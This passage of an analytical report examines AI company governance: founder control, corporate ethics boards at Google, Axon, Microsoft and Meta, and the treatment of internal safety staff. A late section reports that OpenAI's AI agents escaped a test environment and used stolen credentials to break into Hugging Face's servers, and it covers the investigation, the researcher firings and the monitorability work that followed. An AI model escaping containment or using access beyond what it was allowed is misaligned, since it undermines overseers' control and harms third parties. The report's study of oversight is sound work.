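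The sale went ahead in November at $83 a share. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, estimates that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion, including proceeds from a private sale at the same time. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion. A letter about safety was unlikely to deter strategic investors like these. SOC also had no threat to back up its letters, unlike the index provider that pressed companies for climate targets.

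A serious argument for founder control is that founders who cannot be outvoted are free to delay a dangerous model. Delay costs money, and shareholders with a majority of the votes could replace directors who accepted that cost. Popular AI (2026) accepts in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but objects that it leaves decisions about safety and acceptable uses to a small group.

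The votes at Alphabet give the defence some support. Outside shareholders cast most of their votes against even a report on AI training data, so there is little reason to think they would have insisted on slower or safer development if they had been in charge. Investors also seem willing to buy shares with weak voting rights. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 41 percent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, though this may only mean that founders of promising companies can demand better terms.

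But the same votes protect a founder who wants to move faster than is safe, and shareholders could no more overrule that founder than one who is too careful. Founder control makes a company's safety depend more on its founders' judgement, and they usually have a lot of money in the company too. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a good test, which is whether the authority to pause a release remains in place after the company misses a revenue target.

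## Ethics boards at Google, Axon, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Axon, Microsoft and Meta have all set up bodies to review their products on ethical grounds. Any company can agree to such a review, even if its shareholders cannot overrule a founder who holds most of the votes. Google closed its outside council after nine days, while Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to remove or restore a post.

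### Five choices in designing a board

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources. They reason from past cases and corporate governance research, and have no data on which designs reduce harm. But each design choice affects whether a board gets information, has authority, stays independent and can impose consequences on a company that ignores it.

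An ethics board's responsibilities determine what it sees and when. It might advise the directors, review releases and publications, help assess risks, check how the company manages them, interpret its ethics principles or hear from whistleblowers. A board that reviews releases has a say while the company can still hold a model back. Whistleblowers can give it information that managers have not filtered, but only if staff trust the board to be independent of management. Executives take a greater risk in ignoring a board that advises the directors, who can replace them, provided the directors care about more than profit. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may check less carefully if they expect the ethics board to catch mistakes.

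The choice of legal structure often trades information against independence. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask and how the company works, but management can disband the board or punish its members. An outside board is safer from retaliation and can have a contract that makes its decisions binding, but it sees mostly what the company chooses to show it. If the company broke that contract, it might owe damages, but the board could not force it to obey. A developer expecting billions of dollars from a new model might therefore break the contract and pay the damages.

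The choice of members matters most at the start, because a bad first appointment can make the board fail. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a separate committee choose the first members and that the board choose their successors. They would not let a company remove members over the substance of their decisions. Senior people tend to get better information and be taken more seriously, and their resignations probably attract more attention. But they have less time, and a member who attends two meetings a year will struggle to judge a complicated product.

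Voting rules can decide a case. Axon's board voted 8 to 4, or 66.7 percent, against a trial of Taser-armed drones. Under a rule requiring 67 percent, one of the options in the paper, the board would have had no position. Whether the company needs the board's approval to go ahead matters even more. If Axon had needed it, the four votes in favor would not have been enough under any majority rule. A board also needs the right to call its own meetings, or the company can keep it from discussing an emergency. If its decisions are only advisory, the board can still publish them, and its members can threaten to resign.

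Resources affect a board's independence because a company that pays the board directly can threaten to stop paying. They also affect what the board can find out, since a company can bury an important fact in a long document, and a board with money can hire auditors to check what the company tells it. Axon paid its board members at most $165,000 a year in total and, according to the Axon AI Ethics Board, gave the Policing Project $20,000 towards staffing the board and preparing its report. Meta's Oversight Board had an annual budget of $20 million, more than a hundred times Axon's total of about $185,000 plus travel.

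### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) presented it as a complement to the company's internal reviews. Thousands of Google employees had recently protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* describes the council as an attempt to avoid a similar backlash. The eight members were to meet four times a year and write reports on Google's projects, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*.

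Two of the appointments caused trouble immediately. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, which was a contentious field after Maven. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In an open letter of 1 April, Google employees called for James's removal, citing views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* reports that thousands of employees backed the letter. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying that it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

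The council closed before it could review anything, so its failure is poor evidence about whether outside advice can restrain a developer. It is better evidence about who has power over Google, since staff could bring down the council within days, while its members had no formal power over the company. Google could have replaced one or two members but abandoned the whole project, which suggests that it did not value the advice enough to go through a second argument over membership.

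Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. It does not appear to have set up a similar public council since.

### DeepMind's review bodies

DeepMind has had several review bodies. Google reportedly promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, but it never published the board's membership, so outsiders could not judge the board's work.

A panel for DeepMind's health business was much more open. From 2016 its unpaid outside reviewers examined the company's work with British hospitals, commissioned a test of its security and published annual reports. The panel's access and public voice did not protect it from a reorganisation, and it closed after Google announced in November 2018 that it would absorb the health business.

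DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee was an internal body that oversaw the company's human rights policy. Its best-known case is the release of AlphaFold, where it endorsed a plan that outside biologists had already changed. Schuett and colleagues write that the committee "played a key role" in the release, but they cite DeepMind's own account, so their paper is not independent confirmation. The case also did not test whether the committee could stop a release that executives wanted, because everybody involved wanted to publish in some form.

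Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. The combined company, Google DeepMind, says it has a Responsibility and Safety Council with a similar job, led by its chief operating officer and a vice-president for responsibility. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads a separate council on the safety of very advanced AI. These leaders know the models well and are senior enough to be heard, but they work for the company whose releases they review.

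The Responsibility and Safety Council judges projects against Google's AI principles, which Google can rewrite. The 2018 version listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms, but Google removed that list in February 2025. A reviewer who applied the principles faithfully could therefore now approve a weapons project that the 2018 version would have ruled out.

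### Axon's board before the drone

Axon's ethics board had a better start than Google's council, and the strongest evidence of its influence comes from 2020. According to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report*, Axon adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations for Fleet 3, its first product that could read licence plates automatically. Because of the board's concerns, Axon also discontinued a feature that would have let the public capture web pages and social media posts and send them to the police as evidence.

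The Policing Project staffed the board, so it had some interest in a favourable account. But the social media case is more persuasive than the better-known 2019 decision not to sell face recognition, which no one at Axon was then building into a product. In 2020 Axon gave up a social media feature it had already developed, though it probably did not lose much revenue by doing so.

The board also tried to change how Axon thought about its customers. In early meetings, Axon argued that it could not dictate police policies or patrol the misuse of its products. The board replied that the company already controlled some uses through its designs, and that its real customers were the communities its products affected. Axon later hired a vice-president of community impact and created a coalition of community leaders. Those changes are harder to evaluate because they don't show whether Axon's products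 became safer.

### The vote on Taser drones

Axon told its ethics board in 2021 that it planned a Taser that could fit on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the year of work that followed. The board narrowed its review to a trial in which police would use the drone only when getting close to an armed person would endanger an officer. Tasers at the time had a maximum range of 25 feet, so officers facing someone with a gun often used guns themselves. The board first designed the safest trial it could, then voted on whether that trial should happen.

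Axon was willing to adopt demanding safeguards for the weapon. A person would have to decide on every shot, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the rules. Police would need approval from elected legislators and would have to publish a report on each use.

Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce violence, which found mixed results. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10 percent after officers received Tasers, and use of firearms did not fall, though incidents decreased after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used some kind of force 23 percent more often on shifts with Tasers, but the study did not assign Tasers at random. In a Las Vegas training exercise, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force, but they knew they were in no danger.

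The four members who supported the trial pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. The other eight took this seriously but doubted that Axon's rules would work in practice across some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, a problem that no change to the drone could fully solve. Agencies often fail to enforce their own policies, and officers dismissed by one sometimes find work at another.

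On 2 June 2022, less than three weeks after the vote and before the board had explained its reasons, Axon announced Taser drones for a different purpose. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, it proposed installing the drones in schools and other public places, along with surveillance cameras. The board had never evaluated this idea, and Axon told it only shortly before going public. Board member Barry Friedman said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that "I begged Rick not to go public", referring to Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith. Axon had promised to consult the board, but there was no penalty for breaking that promise.

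### What the resignations achieved

Nine of the twelve members resigned. Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022) reports that Smith announced a pause on 5 June, three days after the original announcement, and after one of the nine had told Reuters they were leaving. Smith regretted that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

Axon had gone ahead against the board's advice and made the announcement despite private pleas. Over the next few days, according to Friedman and colleagues, the company kept promoting the idea in the media and showed no sign of reconsidering. The timing suggests that the resignations, unlike the advice, stopped Axon from going ahead. But public criticism was growing at the same time, and the resignations added to it, so the effects of the two cannot be completely separated.

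Axon had earlier dropped the social media feature and changed Fleet 3 on the board's advice alone, perhaps because neither change conflicted with something Smith badly wanted. In a 2019 book, well before the board considered the project, Smith had described a Taser drone stopping a shooting at a daycare centre. The members also acknowledged in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that Axon had rejected their advice on some earlier occasions, and they had stayed. They resigned in June because Axon had broken its promise to consult them and its plan had grown much larger.

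A board member can use resignation as leverage only once, and loses access to the company by resigning. Axon's board disbanded shortly after the resignations. Its former members could still publish a detailed account of the drone project because Axon had already made it public, but they would no longer learn about products Axon was keeping secret.

The resignations also gave investors grounds to challenge Axon. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes nonviolence, proposed that Axon stop developing the drones and cited its failure to consult the ethics board. Axon opposed the proposal. It estimated that police could have used a drone in place of lethal force in 57 percent of fatal shootings, but did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

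### What Axon has done since

Axon kept working towards armed drones. By January 2023 Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers about how to make the drones more acceptable. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* reported that Smith announced partnerships with drone companies at a conference that month, where Axon had been expected to reintroduce the school plan. In July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Axon still had no armed drone for sale that September, although it had originally promised a working prototype within a year.

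TBPN Digest's *Axon President Josh Isner on AI-Powered Policing, the $630M Prepared Acquisition* (2025), a summary of an October 2025 interview, describes Taser drones on school roofs that would fly to an attacker autonomously and engage with the help of targeting software. The summary may be inaccurate and needs confirmation. If it is right, Axon has kept the plan its ethics board resigned over and may be moving towards the autonomy the board ruled out.

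In September 2022 Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which had 11 members in the United States and 7 in Britain by spring 2023. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* calls the council independent and says it reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year. Early review was one of the old board's main recommendations. But The Markup found in 2023 that an Axon executive led the new council and that Axon had apparently removed the old board's reports from its website. Axon has since made the council's 2023 year-end report available.

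The council still existed in April 2026. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists it as an advisory body that gives the directors insight into new technology and helps with training and product reviews. Access to the directors could be an improvement, since the old board dealt mainly with executives. The description does not mention any power to block a product.

Axon has also returned to face recognition with the trial in Edmonton. Sentinel Colorado reports that the roughly 50 participating officers would not see matches during the trial, and that people would review the results later at the station. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch.

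The old board had wanted better and more equal accuracy, and open democratic debate before any city adopted the technology. Axon admits that distance, lighting and angle can still affect results more for people with darker skin. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's assessment of the project on the day the police announced the project, which left no time to review it beforehand.

### Microsoft's committee and its office

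Microsoft divides ethical review between two internal bodies. Aether, a committee of researchers, engineers and other staff, advises the company's leadership on difficult questions about AI. Schuett and colleagues counted 20 members on the committee, which regularly invites engineers to its working groups. The Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, writes the company's internal rules and reviews "sensitive uses".

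Microsoft staff have to refer a project to the company's review office if it could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft reported in 2024 that the office had received more than 900 referrals since 2019, including over 300 in 2023. These figures show that staff use the process, but not how often the office refuses a project or how often executives overrule the office.

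Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped lead the company's Aether committee, said in 2018 that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee's work, and had written limits on use into other contracts. He did not name the customers or give the amounts. In April 2019 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had refused to supply face recognition for a California police force's cars and body cameras. The force wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped, and Microsoft feared errors would fall mostly on women and minorities.

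That refusal became public two months before Axon accepted its own board's advice against face recognition on body cameras. Because two companies with different review bodies reached much the same decision, it is more likely that research on biased algorithms and pressure from civil liberties groups influenced both. The review bodies could still have mattered, since somebody inside each company had to take the research seriously.

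Microsoft's clearest restriction came in June 2022, when it announced that it would withdraw public tools meant to infer people's emotions, age or gender from their faces, and would make customers apply to use its face recognition service. Natasha Crampton, who led the Office of Responsible AI, said experts did not agree on what "emotions" meant or whether software could read them reliably. Microsoft kept the emotion technology for an app that helps blind people. Customers could see this change, so it is better evidence than an unnamed lost sale. But it affected only a small part of Microsoft's business, and it is little evidence of whether the office could delay a flagship AI model.

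Both bodies remained after layoffs in 2023 eliminated a separate ethics team. They are still part of Microsoft, whose executives can change the bodies' powers.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board judges posts on Meta's social networks and has no authority over how the company trains or releases AI models. It is still a useful comparison because it can make binding decisions and publishes them, which makes its influence much easier to measure.

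Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, which it pays several years in advance. The trust funds a company that contracts the board's members and employs its staff. Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It appointed the trustees, but they manage the company, so Meta cannot easily punish a ruling by withholding pay. Members work part-time for a reported six-figure salary. They serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and a committee of the board proposes new members.

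Meta's Oversight Board takes cases from users and from the company. When it rules on a post, Meta normally has seven days to comply unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta has to respond within 60 days but can reject the recommendations.

In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened political opponents with violence in a speech streamed on Facebook. Meta judged the video newsworthy and left it up. The Oversight Board issued a binding order to remove it and recommended a more serious sanction, a six-month suspension of Hun Sen's accounts, which Meta was free to reject. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

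Meta has nevertheless adopted much of the board's advice. At the end of 2025 the board reported that Meta had implemented about 75 percent of its more than 300 recommendations. No other ethics body in this comparison has a comparable record. But a small clarification counts the same as a major reform in that figure, and a board that wants to be effective may recommend things the company is likely to accept. The board distinguishes changes it can verify from those Meta only reports, which makes its count more credible.

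Some of the board's recommendations have concerned AI. In February 2024 it ruled that Meta could leave up an altered video of President Joe Biden, but called the company's policy on manipulated media incoherent. Two months later, partly in response, Meta said it would label a much wider range of AI-generated content. This changed how Meta handled the output of AI systems, but the ruling did not limit the systems themselves.

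Even this board, with its budget and legal independence, has had trouble getting information. While it was considering Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, the company told it that a programme giving prominent users special treatment affected only a small number of decisions. In September 2021, the board learned from press reports and a whistleblower that the programme covered millions of users. The following month, it said Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming".

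In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, relaxed its rules on hateful conduct and cut back automated enforcement against less serious violations. These changes affected far more posts than the board could review. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and for not saying publicly whether it had first studied their effect on human rights. It asked Meta to assess that effect and report publicly. The board could still overturn decisions on individual posts, but it had no power to block the new rules.

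### How the bodies compare

| Body | Who sits on it | Force of its decisions | Clearest effect | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | 8 outsiders | Advisory | None | Closed in 2019 after nine days |
| DeepMind's review committee | Employees | Internal review | Endorsed the plan for AlphaFold | Google DeepMind now has an executive-led council |
| Axon's ethics board | 11 or 12 outsiders | Advisory | Axon dropped a social media feature | Disbanded in 2022, replaced by a new council |
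| Microsoft's Aether and Office of Responsible AI | Employees | Advice and internal rules | Withdrawal of emotion recognition tools | Outlasted the layoffs of 2023 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Outsiders, 22 in 2023 | Binding on posts, advisory on policy | Hundreds of recommendations, most implemented | Kept its powers over posts after the 2025 changes |

The companies created these bodies voluntarily and decided what they could review. The bodies had the most influence over particular features and posts, and much less when a chief executive wanted to change direction. Axon accepted its board's advice on licence plates but announced the school drones against the board's wishes. Meta obeyed rulings on individual posts but later changed the rules that applied to billions of posts. Google executives rewrote the principles that the company's reviewers were applying.

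Confidentiality may explain part of this pattern, particularly at Microsoft and Google DeepMind. But where outsiders can see a conflict over strategy, the company has usually gone ahead with its plans.

The companies differ most in the consequences of ignoring their reviewers. Meta would have broken a formal commitment if it had refused a ruling on a post. After nine public resignations, Axon paused its project within days but kept the underlying plan. An employee who disagrees with a decision at Microsoft or Google DeepMind can complain or leave, but has less legal protection than an independent board member would.

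Independence did not guarantee survival. Google's outside board lasted nine days and Axon's lasted four years, while Microsoft's internal bodies still operate. Internal reviewers may last longer because they are useful to the company, or because they are less likely to embarrass it. Meta has kept an outside board going by funding it years in advance, an arrangement that an AI developer could copy fairly easily.

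Meta's system of binding rulings would be harder to copy. The Oversight Board can take up to 90 days to decide an ordinary case, and Meta can restore a post if the board finds that removing it was a mistake. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want an answer much sooner, and a mistaken approval might be impossible to reverse. A board with a binding vote on releases would need to start work during training and have its own access to test results, and the developer would have to agree in advance to wait for its decision.

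## Ethics and safety staff inside AI companies

Any board that votes on releasing an AI model depends on ethics and safety staff to test the model and report what it can do. The company whose products these staff criticise pays their salaries and can dismiss them.

### How a review moves through a company

In the most formal kind of review, the product team fills in an impact assessment before anyone builds the product, and a committee has to approve the product if the answers point to a sensitive use. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed ethics workers at technology companies and found that only a small minority described a process like this. Many teams asked for advice only after they had trained a model and the launch date was set, and others never asked.

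Reviewers choose tests to suit the product. For a hiring tool, they might compare error rates for men and women. Safety staff at frontier developers also test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Ethics staff often find it easier to identify a problem than to get it fixed. Fixing a biased model may require collecting new data or relabeling the old data, and the money usually comes out of the product team's budget. The product manager also controls the schedule. Most reviewers can recommend a delay but cannot order one, so they have to persuade the product manager or find an executive to overrule the manager. A former ethics worker whom the researchers call Morgan said that vice-presidents sometimes refused to back the ethics team if that meant delaying a launch.

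Promotion rules make it harder for ethics and safety staff to persuade product teams. Companies tend to judge those teams on numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. If an engineer holds up a launch to fix a bias problem, the cost can show up in the next quarterly figures, but no metric records any harm the fix prevents.

### What ethics workers told Stanford researchers

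Ali and colleagues, three of whom were at Stanford University and one at Google, contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Most interviewees were current or former ethics workers, and four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. Their employers had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand staff. The researchers also attended about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

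Few of the ethics workers met open hostility. Colleagues generally said they wanted to help, but the ethics workers lacked the money, staff and authority to make changes, so they relied on persuasion. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams "make a better product". Another found out which members of a team had the most influence before deciding whom to invite to a meeting.

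This sometimes worked, but the results depended on who happened to be present, and they were easily lost because companies kept reorganising their teams. One intern had three bosses in three months. At another company, a director in charge of automated products told the researchers he had never needed to consult the fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias.

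Ethics workers also struggled to produce the numbers their companies wanted. Engineers who tried a fairness tool would ask what score they had to reach, such as 80 or 85 percent, but often no law or agreed standard set one. The intern's team had to prove that leaving a feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, and never saw strong enough evidence.

Speaking up carried a personal risk. One worker, called Dave in the study, started the ethics programme at a company but left because he expected to become the person who had to tell a team to cancel a launch, with no protection if he did. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

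The sample is small, and the researchers did not check whether any product became safer or more harmful. Many people refused to take part because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the study may miss the most secretive companies. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk. But the researchers also contacted ten product managers separately, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six is a tiny sample too, but their answers do not depend on how ethics workers see themselves.

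### What newer studies add

The work of ethics and safety staff has become more professional. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, staff often discovered bias by accident or after a public scandal. More recent studies describe specialist jobs, routine fairness tests and, at some companies, documentation that counts towards an employee's performance targets.

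Resources for responsible AI work have not kept up. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave it lower priority than other AI development. Reviewers had to fit their tests into product teams' schedules, and some said they could only do surface-level checks. Startups had even more trouble than large companies. Five of the nine researchers worked at Microsoft, which might have given them a reason to understate the industry's problems, so their finding that the problem persists is fairly credible.

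Most of the underlying evidence still comes from employees' accounts of their own work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two used controlled experiments. The research also covers fairness and explainability much more than frontier developers' tests for catastrophic risks.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a project at one organisation to improve templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI (RAI). Researchers sat in on eleven governance and project meetings in 2023, along with four working sessions, and concluded that the larger problem was practitioners' resistance to using such tools at all. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports emotional and moral fatigue among practitioners, and argues that companies should build ethical checks into development instead of relying on the resolve of a few individuals.

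*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term in its title to describe a review process that remains on paper but loses its influence as competition speeds up. The term is useful because, unlike "ethics washing", it does not assume the company was insincere when it set up the process. However, the paper's comparison of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft relies on public documents, which rarely show how a decision was made.

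### Whether a written code changes decisions

Companies could also try to make every engineer more careful by adopting a code of ethics. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer.

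The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told one group that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the other that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to the same 11 dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure.

The code had no statistically significant effect on any of the 11 decisions for either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43 percent) were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38 percent).

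Knowing about the real scandal may have mattered more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case would have written the software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. But the researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

The experiment might have detected a small effect with a larger sample. It gave participants only two choices, while real dilemmas offer more. Participants said what they would do, without pressure from a boss, deadline or bonus. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what the code added to that message. It did not test a code that a company enforces by refusing launches or disciplining managers.

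### Dismissals and closed teams

Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Timnit Gebru's case as proof of the risks. In 2020, Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including biased training data and heavy energy use. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says it fired her.

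Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that Gebru had not allowed enough time for internal review. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest. In February 2021 Google also dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The paper was still published. Google promised to change how it reviews research and handles departures, but neither woman got her job back.

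Other companies closed whole teams. Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 people at its peak in 2020. Microsoft cut it to seven people in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023, while rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI group.

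Both companies said the work would continue elsewhere. Moving specialists into product teams can make sense because it involves them earlier, which many of the Stanford study's interviewees wanted. But a reviewer who moves may report to the manager whose launch they might need to delay.

OpenAI has broken up three safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The superalignment team worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but dissolved it in May 2024 after its two leaders resigned. OpenAI then closed the AGI readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were ready for AI as capable as people. In August 2026 it split up the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks.

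Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 around half of OpenAI's safety staff had left within a few months. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Miles Brundage, who led the AGI readiness team, said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former senior employee said that Aleksander Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". OpenAI later reassigned him.

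Resignations continued in 2026 at both Anthropic and OpenAI. 10News reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. Around the same time, a researcher quit OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. KFGO also reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who opposed letting ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

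These departures are weak evidence about any particular safety decision. Safety researchers can easily find other jobs, and Leike went to Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on publishing work about the risks of advanced AI, but Fortune (2024) noted that he could not speak for everyone who had left. Still, so many experienced people left OpenAI with similar complaints that career opportunities alone are unlikely to explain the departures.

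### The firings at OpenAI in October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact. Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

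METR published a detailed report in late August. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused any requests from METR or Redwood Research, another outside group. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Within three weeks, OpenAI had fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

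OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke its rules on sensitive information. The company described a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026) and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

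A developer has good reasons to enforce such rules. Details of a security breach can help the next attacker, and a leak about an unreleased model can help a competitor. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to publish its evidence about individual employees.

The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reject this explanation. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that they believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. Balesni said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They set out their case in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on social media.

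- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". The letter says he tried to follow the policies of the time, which OpenAI was still developing during the investigation.
- **Wang** said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
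- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which means that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to spot dangerous plans. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had reported in September on concerns that the model's design would be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their work.

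The two accounts agree on more than the public argument suggests. The researchers accept that Korbak and Balesni communicated closely with outsiders and that Wang opened a sensitive email, but they dispute that this broke any rule in force at the time or justified dismissal. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter describes them as unfinished. The written policies, the messages and the investigation's findings would probably settle much of this, but OpenAI had published none of them when it answered the letter on 9 October.

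OpenAI's motive is harder to establish, because a company can enforce a real rule and get rid of inconvenient employees at the same time. The same difficulty arose in an earlier case, when OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, mainly for sharing a document with outsiders. He says the company told him it would have given him only a warning if he had not also sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

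The firings could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right about the rules. An employee who does not know what Korbak did wrong has good reason to tell METR as little as possible, which would make the next investigation less useful. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to outside evaluators and to state clearly how employees may work with them. Clear rules would also help the company protect its secrets.

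### When staff pressure changed a decision

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the best-known success for employees. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against the company's work on military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and days later it published AI principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons. It seems to have given up valuable work, since leaked emails suggested that it had expected the project to grow from $15 million to $250 million a year.

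The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Google dropped its ban on weapons work after less than seven years, and five months later, in July 2025, it won a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million. Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

OpenAI staff won former employees more freedom to criticise the company, which directly affected oversight. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After this became public in May 2024, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

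Ordinary confidentiality agreements remained in place. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in an open letter that these agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories gave few details about what they had seen. Without more detail, outsiders could not judge how serious the risks were.

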